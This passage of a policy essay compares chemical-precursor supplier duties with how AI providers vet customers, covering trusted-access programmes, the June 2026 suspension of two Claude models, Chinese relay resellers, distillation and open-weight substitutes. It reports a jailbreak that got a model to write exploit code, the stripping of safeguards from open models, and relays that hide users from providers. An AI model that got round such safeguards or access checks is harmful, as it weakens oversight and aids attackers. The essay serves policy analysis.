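A list of controlled substances also helps sellers know when they have to check, since no company could investigate every buyer of every solvent. But legislators have to anticipate which chemicals will matter, and they cannot strictly control something as common as isopropanol everywhere. The EU instead restricted its export to one destination. This left most customers unaffected, but it relied on exporters to notice that the rules for a familiar product had changed.

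Quantity thresholds keep buyer checks manageable by exempting purchases too small to matter much. They work well for chemical weapons, since an army needs hundreds of tonnes, but less well for methamphetamine, because a home laboratory can run on packets of cold medicine. The US limit for pharmacies therefore had to be nine grams a month, low enough to inconvenience ordinary people with colds.

Checking buyers may depend most on whether someone other than the buyer can verify the buyer's claims. Sellers can usually verify identity, company registration and licences because a public body keeps the records. They usually can't verify a stated purpose, and the best they can do is compare it with the customer's trade and the size of the order. This comparison is rough, but a Brooklyn shell company that wanted millions of pounds of textile solvent a year would have failed it.

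## Checking customers before they get a capable AI model

Like chemical sellers, AI providers can check a customer's identity against public records but have trouble checking what the customer wants the product for. An ordinary user may never face either check. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mainly vet customers who want capabilities, mostly in cybersecurity and biology, that the companies withhold from the public versions of their models.

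### Identity checks

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 as a condition for using its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business gives its legal name, its address and, on request, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person shows a physical government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open many accounts with the same passport.

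Anthropic requires much the same evidence, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Applicants who fail get several attempts and can then contact the company, and users can appeal account bans. OpenAI is stricter in that its staff cannot override or explain a result, and applicants learn from the refusal notice whether they can retry or appeal.

### Access to withheld capabilities

Providers restrict some requests that defenders have good reason to make, such as writing code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable. The trusted-access programmes that loosen these restrictions for cybersecurity are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's Daybreak, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. OpenAI also has two biology programmes, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

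| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming software flaws | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
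| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models | OpenAI |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team | A cyber model that finds and repairs software flaws | Google |
| OpenAI, biology research access | Organisations | General models for legitimate biology work | OpenAI |
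| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university laboratories | Specialised life-science models | OpenAI |

An organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and it keeps any lower tier it has qualified for. OpenAI allows another attempt at Daybreak verification only if the process offers one. Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic requires the most detailed evidence for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client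 reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with a registry or the issuing body, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

Companies with their own testing teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

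For Daybreak, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. The key makes it harder for someone to bypass the review by stealing an approved account.

Google says less about how it chooses customers. It had published no selection criteria when it restricted an earlier cyber model in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). It launched Fairwind in September, giving priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms, and had more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google checks applicants' security history and record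 of ethical operations.

OpenAI's checks for biology access come closest to the European test for explosives ingredients, in which the seller compares the stated use with the customer's trade. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission, and applicants must prove their affiliation and authority to apply. Customers must also name someone responsible for overseeing access and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, a verified owner or administrator must separately give final approval, so an applicant without that role cannot switch on the model alone.

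These approvals generally cover a customer's internal work. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in products for outside customers and directs firms that want to build them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic reviews each service for outside customers separately. It may approve a service if the firm's own staff run the model and deliver the finished work, but it does not yet accept applications for products that let users prompt the model themselves.

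### The June 2026 shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for new AI models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing requirement, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a company in a lawsuit over what happened next.)

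Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

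At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

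Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's tests found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the shutdown took little away from attackers. It also cut off a great many people who were using Fable for other things.

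On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption did not mention Fable. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

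The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to major new models and to report serious jailbreaks promptly. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

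In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary that process is, and Kessler's answer makes that doubt reasonable.

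### What Anthropic could not tell about its users

Anthropic could have verified every user's identity and still not known which of them to block as foreign nationals. For export purposes, a foreign national is broadly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic's identity check accepts both French passports and US driver's licences, but a French passport holder may be a lawful permanent resident, and many foreign nationals have a US driver's licence.

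Users of other companies' products were even harder to identify, because their requests reached Anthropic through those companies. Businesses had built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents, and Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that these businesses might need export controls on API calls from those tools and agents too.

Even Mythos went offline for everyone, because Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use it, and an organisation's staff can include people of many nationalities. The Commerce Department resolved this on 26 June by exempting the partners' foreign employees as well, so that approval of an organisation covered everyone who worked there. Anthropic's programme also works largely this way, since an approved organisation's administrator decides which colleagues get access.

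Providers had little reason to record immigration status, because remote use of software had not previously required an export licence. Calling this simply a failure of customer vetting would therefore be unfair. A chemical supplier might also struggle if the government told it on a Friday evening to separate its customers' employees by nationality, but it could at least stop deliveries abroad, because each delivery has an address.

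### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors, but never for such a broad group of people.

The letter's legal grounds were a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a rule against exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country.

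Much of the dispute is about the word "release". A person who uses a model through an API sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this does not release the technology, and cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that potential access was not enough to count as a release. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend those controls to remote access, a sign that existing law does not already cover it.

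The department could reply that access lets a rival copy the technology through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's original source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as an export.

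Rozenshtein also suggests that the answers themselves could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop items such as equipment for cyberattacks. I find this argument more convincing because the answers do reach the user. However, it would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on all access, and the letter named the models without identifying any controlled item they would help someone make.

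Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. The military-intelligence rule looks like the weaker of the two grounds, because it concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreigners from all countries. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit did not settle whether the legal basis was sound.

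### Checking who rents computing power

In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies, which rent out the computing power needed to train AI models, vet customers who use enough of it to train the most advanced ones. Smaller customers would be exempt, much as quantity thresholds exempt small buyers of chemicals.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

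Such a rule could catch someone training their own dangerous model, which vetting API customers cannot do. It would miss someone who only wants to misuse a finished model, because that takes far less computing power.

### Objections to vetting

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their identity documents. Anthropic says that a contractor, Persona Identities, holds the images and that Anthropic does not train its models on them. Anthropic can still view the records through Persona, for instance to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them in a legal process. These limits seem sensible, but a thief could still break into Persona's systems. Vetting whole organisations puts less data at risk, because not every employee has to send in a passport.

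Exclusion is probably the more serious problem. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer described submitting an ID and a selfie, seeing a message that verification had succeeded, and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. Another user, ryanlldridge, had sent a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document. The reply was that an organisation can lose its eligibility to retry after a rejection. Forum posts cannot show how common such cases are, since people whose verification works have little reason to write about it.

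Access also depends on where the customer is. A user asked in *Organization Verification Policy* whether a Russian passport would make someone ineligible wherever they lived. Daybreak is not available in every region. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for US companies and institutions only, and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The plan for academic laboratories still covers only US universities, so a small laboratory elsewhere has to apply as an institution under a business agreement.

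People who use a model through another company's product can find that neither company will verify them. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude was refusing most prompts. Anthropic had told the developer to ask Cursor about verification, but Cursor replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to larger business customers first. Anthropic now has an application route for platforms that support its programme.

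Providers mainly respond that rejected applicants lose only the restricted functions. Anthropic's public models still review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts, and independent researchers can apply for Defense Access. This is a fair answer for most software developers, but not for someone whose job is to confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

Another objection is that private companies decide who counts as legitimate. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists some of the factors Anthropic considers, including the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible checks against diversion, but a competent security firm could fail them because of the country it works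 in. OpenAI does not explain individual verification decisions, so an applicant may not know what to correct.

Companies can also make mistakes that affect many customers at once. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would get access back.

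A public authority could have clearer duties and could check information that companies cannot, such as a criminal record. The EU's licensing system for individuals who want restricted explosives ingredients works this way. But the June directive was a poor model for public control of AI. The government acted through a private letter, and when it lifted the restriction, it set no criteria for imposing it again and promised no hearing or appeal. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would address more of this objection than simply moving the decision from a company to an official.

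### How far the chemical conditions hold

Vetting chemical customers worked best where a few suppliers controlled a product that buyers could not easily get elsewhere. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, which makes vetting manageable. But in its own tests after the Amazon report, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also reproduce the results. Refusing a customer therefore matters most when the restricted model can do something that other available models cannot.

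Chemical sellers can also consult public lists to see when a check is necessary. AI providers mostly decide this for themselves. OpenAI requires Daybreak Red, for which only organisations can apply, before it reduces refusals on its GPT-6.2 Astra model. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in Defense Access, which individuals can get. The two offers aren't equivalent because their safeguards differ, but a new provider would find no agreed standard to copy. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. This would give AI companies something closer to a chemical schedule, though officials would have to update it often.

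Order size is a much weaker clue in AI than in chemicals. The size of Alcolac's 120-ton order should have raised questions on its own, but a few answers from a model may be enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users cap how many people an organisation can give access to, but do little to restrict what each of them can do.

Providers have a clear advantage over chemical suppliers because they can withdraw access after approving a customer. They also need to check that the approved customer is still the one using it. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys, the codes that software uses to sign in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys. A thief can therefore use a stolen key for only a short time, but could use a stolen drum of solvent until someone found it.

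The evidence applicants must give of their purpose varies widely between tiers. For Red Team Access, Anthropic can check accreditations and published work with someone other than the applicant. This is better evidence than most end-use declarations, and a shell company like NuKraft would have found it hard to produce. For Defense Access, an individual proves their identity, attests to some security measures and describes their work. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days, and a criminal with a real passport and a believable story might pass.

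## Resale and the switch to other suppliers

Vetting a customer achieves little if that customer resells the product, or if a refused buyer can get something similar elsewhere. Chemical makers dealt with resale mainly by pressuring distributors, the companies that buy in bulk and sell smaller amounts to users.

### What chemical distributors agreed to

In 1991 the US association of chemical distributors, now the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, adopted Responsible Distribution, its counterpart to Responsible Care. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, traces it to pressure from manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors' safety practices, and their contracts let them inspect distributors' sites freely. A distributor with many suppliers faced a different inspection from each one, so a common code and audit saved it trouble.

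The distributors' code requires them to help users handle, use and dispose of products properly, and to do more for riskier products. They must also "cease doing business with customers whose practices are inconsistent" with the code. This is firmer than the manufacturers' code, which let each company decide whether to stop selling to a customer. But the rule still works better against careless customers than dishonest ones, who may have excellent handling practices.

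The association made its checks stricter over the 1990s. At first members assessed themselves. The association suspended several that missed the 1992 deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. From October 1994 members had to mail their policies to an outside verifier. Three refused and lost their membership in 1995. In May 1998 the association voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them. By April 2000 the auditor had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their systems and pay for a second audit.

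All of these companies lost their membership for refusing to take part. Nash reports no expulsions for audit findings. The association also kept the names secret, so a manufacturer might notice that a distributor was no longer a member without learning why.

The standard audit checked whether a distributor had a procedure, such as one for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, but not whether its staff followed it. Seven large manufacturers, including Dow and ExxonMobil, therefore negotiated a second kind of inspection, which described how workers actually unloaded the trucks. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for the inspections and could read the reports before signing or renewing a contract.

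Manufacturers seem to have used their power over distributors. Nash cites a study of 16 mid-sized chemical companies, all of which said they required much more of their distributors than they had before Responsible Care. A handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The sample is small and the companies were describing their own conduct, but their account is plausible, because a distributor can keep trading after leaving a trade association but may have nothing to sell if it loses its main supplier. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

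### How brokers broke the link

Brokers can buy and resell a chemical without ever storing it, so there may be no warehouse for an auditor to visit. Brokers also have little reason to join an association that would audit them.

Resale can limit what a manufacturer knows about where its product goes. The thiodiglycol sold to Iraq and Iran passed through companies in several countries. Each sale could look like ordinary trade between two businesses, and the manufacturer had records of only the first.

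US drug law closes part of this gap by putting duties on brokers. A broker in the United States who arranges the sale of a listed chemical between two foreign countries has the same notification and record-keeping duties as an exporter, even if the chemical never enters the United States. The law can't do much about a broker who works from abroad.

### The market in resold AI access

US providers do not allow people in China to use their leading models, but resellers there advertise openly and take payment in yuan (Feldman, 2026, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*). An occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business (The Information, *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

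The resellers run relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. A relay is a server, usually outside China, that accepts a customer's request, forwards it to the provider through its own account, and sends back the answer. The provider sees the relay's account and location, from which it can learn nothing about the real user. Legitimate aggregators also pass requests to several providers, but under agreements with them.

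In *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single company could shut the market down.

The number of servers does not show how many customers there are. Almost all of the servers in the first group ran one of two free programs that anyone can install, and some developers run a private relay to keep their data away from resellers. Traffic is a better sign of serious use. In one cluster hosted in the United States, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days.

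Resold access usually costs one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of use, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a smaller discount at the most reputable relays, which charged $7.50 for a million tokens (small chunks of text) generated by Claude Opus 4.8, compared with $4.20 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

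Some of the discount comes from sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many customers and collecting free trial credit, and some from stolen payment cards. Resellers also cheat their customers by substituting weaker models. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays. Qian reports that what the relays sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with about 84 per cent for the real model.

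The relay can also keep every question and answer that passes through it. Several Chinese developers said resellers make their real profit by selling these records, which other companies could use to train models. Qian could not verify how common such sales are.

Few businesses in this market work at more than one level. Some obtain accounts, others run the relays, and others buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies. When a provider closes a relay's accounts, the customers and account suppliers remain, so a replacement can be running within hours.

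### Affiliates of banned companies

A large company may not need a relay if it owns a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the entity operates. But by July 2026 Anthropic was stepping up detection after reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and others had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around its restrictions, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026).

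An ownership rule depends on ownership records, which may list a customer's immediate shareholder but not who owns that shareholder. The 50 per cent threshold also does not cover a company that a Chinese group controls through a smaller stake. If the customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic has to rely partly on the platform's screening.

The US government has had similar trouble with AI chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance stating that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China require a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) takes the guidance as a sign that US firms had been making such sales illicitly. The firms may also have misread an unclear rule, since the department let buyers keep using the chips they already had.

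In November the department dealt with a related gap, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries.

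Two features of the chip rule would also help with AI access. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent is based, so a chain of subsidiaries does not change the result. It also continues to apply after the first sale, even to an owner who had no part in the original export. Anthropic's terms, by contrast, bind the customer that accepted them, and a relay's customers have not accepted them.

### What providers and Washington can do about resale

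The US government has concentrated on distillation (training one model on another's answers). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale, partly through relays (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

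The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied abilities from several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. This could be a drafting error and doesn't show that the general accusation is wrong, though it makes it harder to judge how much DeepSeek's models owed to distillation.

Team Cymru's data is also inconclusive. Seventeen relays sent about 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they received, which Markovic says could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. But coding assistants also send far more data than they receive, because they resend files and earlier messages with each request. The researchers could not read any of the content.

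Congress is considering penalties for companies that extract abilities from US models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) by 43 votes to none in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would create a public list of these companies and authorise sanctions against them. The government could also put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, according to FDD Action (2026). The White House issued a memorandum on the same problem the day after the vote, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *BLADE Act* (2026), which has nearly the same stated purpose.

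The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argues that existing hacking and trade-secret laws probably cannot stop extraction on this scale. But it objects that the House bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a private contract could determine who faces government sanctions. The definition also matters for resellers, because those that serve only students and programmers may not be extracting anything.

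Providers can act without new laws. The three agencies advise them to look for unusual patterns of use and to exchange information with cloud platforms and aggregators, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each one. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found, so they can investigate the accounts behind each relay as a group.

The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The customs officers who reportedly replaced a thiodiglycol cargo with water knew what they had intercepted, but a provider acts on a statistical suspicion. If the suspicion is wrong, a legitimate customer gets worse answers without knowing why.

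The experience of chemical distributors applies most directly to authorised middlemen. According to the agencies, distillers also send requests through cloud platforms and through aggregators that automatically hide details about users. If these companies have contracts with a provider, the provider could require them to vet their customers, accept an outside audit and help trace repeated abuse, and could stop supplying those that refuse. Losing access would matter much less to a relay operator with disposable accounts.

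### How drug makers changed ingredients and countries

Makers of illegal drugs have repeatedly responded to controls by changing ingredients. In 1980 the United States tightened control of the chemical P2P, then the main precursor of illegal methamphetamine, and many producers switched to ephedrine. The 1989 federal rule covered bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine but largely exempted medicines containing them, so producers bought tablets. After the 1995 rule covered ephedrine tablets, producers relied more on pseudoephedrine tablets, which the 1997 rule then addressed.

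Production also moved abroad, with Mexican producers supplying more of the American market as US pharmacies restricted cold medicine. Mexico then banned most uses of pseudoephedrine in 2008, and large producers there returned to P2P, which they made from other chemicals. P2P had been the original ingredient, before it was restricted almost 30 years earlier.

The fentanyl trade changed in a similar way. In 2017 the UN placed two fentanyl precursors under international control, and in 2022 it added three more chemicals as producers switched to alternatives. In 2019 China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Chinese sellers then shipped less of the finished drug and more of the ingredients, which Mexican groups made into fentanyl.

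When rules cover only specific chemicals, drug producers can switch to unlisted ones. But switching takes time, new suppliers and sometimes more skill, which helps explain why hospital admissions fell for months after some of the methamphetamine rules before rising again. The need to switch can also favour large criminal groups, which can manage the change more easily than someone with a home laboratory.

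Iraq had fewer alternatives. Frans van Anraat was its only remaining source of thiodiglycol, so stopping him as well might have cut off the supply.

### How far open-weight models are a substitute

An open-weight model resembles an uncontrolled precursor, except that users can copy it for free. A person who downloads one does not need an account and can remove many of its safeguards with further training. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best public US models.

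Whether those months matter depends on the task. They made no difference to the results behind the June shutdown, which Kimi K2.7 could reproduce.

The lag matters more for harder attacks. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The network was hardened but not actively defended, and the models had their safeguards off and, because of a setup error, some extra access. In December, an attacker limited to abilities from the spring would have been far less dangerous than one with the newer models.

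Criminals already use both resold access and models from other suppliers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

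These findings support both sides of the argument about restrictions. Attackers can get useful AI without a provider's approval. But some buy resold access even though open models are free to download, which suggests that open models are not a complete substitute, or at least that running one is inconvenient. Most of what the centre saw did not require the restricted abilities.

Resale may also make the substitutes better. The three US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If a company distils a restricted model and publishes the resulting weights, an ability can pass from a supplier with safeguards to users whom no supplier can monitor. The Center for Data Innovation warns that such a copy may keep the original's capabilities but lose its safeguards. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers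 to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. That seems right, because Chinese developers also do their own research, which would continue even if distillation stopped.

### Does leakage make the duties pointless?

The case against supplier duties is that they burden honest customers but barely inconvenience dishonest ones. An independent developer who fails an identity check may lose access with no appeal, while a customer in Beijing can buy the same model at a large discount. Qian argues that each new control has also created a business in evading it, which harms people who never wanted to use AI. For example, poor people who sell images of their faces to these businesses may later find that someone has used the images for financial fraud.

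The usual reply is that duties still make misuse slower, more expensive and easier to trace. The point about expense is weak for ordinary models, because resold access costs less than official access. But a relay may secretly supply a weaker model, and its operator can read and sell everything the customer types. Someone planning a serious crime has more reason to worry about this than a student, who might accept it for a discount.

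Relays also make harmful requests harder to trace. Qian points out that a provider that sees a harmful request from a relay cannot identify the person who sent it, and that a careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts. But the relay has a location, and its operator may hold the full record of the conversation. Investigators who can reach the operator might recover more than they could from an anonymous download, but they will rarely be able to reach the operator without help from the country where the operator lives.

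Delay is the strongest part of the reply, at least in cybersecurity. Defenders who get a model several months before attackers have anything comparable can use it to find and repair flaws. The benefit depends on how much they repair, because attackers can exploit any remaining flaws once they have a similar model. In biology, a few months may be too short to develop a vaccine or improve laboratory security, so the same delay could help less.

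The leaks described so far also mostly involve models on general sale. Evidence that relays can sell these models to anyone who pays does not show that they can supply models restricted to a small number of vetted organisations. A trusted-access programme could therefore work even while a ban on ordinary use in China fails, but its success would not show that other restrictions are working.

### What evidence would decide it

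The price of resold access could help settle the question, much as the street price of methamphetamine did. Chinese developers already rank well-known relays by current price and uptime. If a crackdown restricts supply, prices should rise and reliability should fall, and researchers could track how long the effect lasts. They would also need to buy access and test which model they receive, since a relay could keep its price steady by supplying a worse model.

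Now is a good time to do this. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips and Tokens* describes an aggressive clampdown in November 2026 by the US government and American AI companies. If relay prices hardly change over the next several months, that will cast doubt on the claim that these measures make access harder. If prices rise and then quickly fall back, the pattern would resemble what followed the methamphetamine shutdown of 1995.

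Prices don't measure harm, so investigators would also need to record which model an attacker used and how they obtained it. More vetting by API providers would do little to prevent serious incidents if nearly all of them involved open models, but if many involved resold access, the providers' controls would matter more and closing relays might prevent attacks. Since attackers can switch routes, researchers should compare the total number of attacks before and after a crackdown, not just the number that used the blocked route.

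The third measure is the lag between restricted and open models on specific dangerous tasks. General benchmarks are a poor guide, because an open model can be months behind overall and still do the task a restriction was meant to prevent. Testers would first have to remove the open model's safeguards, as an attacker would. If the open model then matches the restricted one on a task, the provider has little reason to keep burdening customers who want that ability.

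### Duties for those who release or host open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot vet later users or withdraw the model from them, so its most useful duties come before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed, and withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. It can also offer the model through an API first, where it can still correct mistakes. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights.

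US export law does less here. The November rule removed the special export classification for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes, and that classification never covered published weights. The rule's limits on computing power could still slow some Chinese developers before they have a model to release.

Hosting companies are easier to reach than people who download models. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which runs the model and sells access. The company sees the account, the payment and the requests, and it can refuse or stop the service. It is in the same position as an API provider, so there is little reason to give it lighter duties because someone else trained the model.

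Websites that distribute model files have less control, since they do not see what happens after a download. They could still require developers to publish their safety tests and ask where training data came from. Qian found several collections of Claude's outputs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with no clear source. The websites could also remove versions altered specifically to assist with attacks. Removing a file does not delete the copies people have already made, so removal works best in the first hours after upload.

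A company that only rents out computing power knows less, but it can identify its customers and notice very large orders. These duties don't affect people who have a model's files and enough hardware of their own to run it. Their number will probably grow as smaller models improve, so testing before release matters more than anything a host can do afterwards.

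## Passing hazard information down the supply chain and back up

Honest buyers need their supplier to tell them what can go wrong and how to prevent it, since vetting does little for their safety. In the EU, buyers of chemicals must also pass some of what they learn back up the supply chain.

### The safety data sheet

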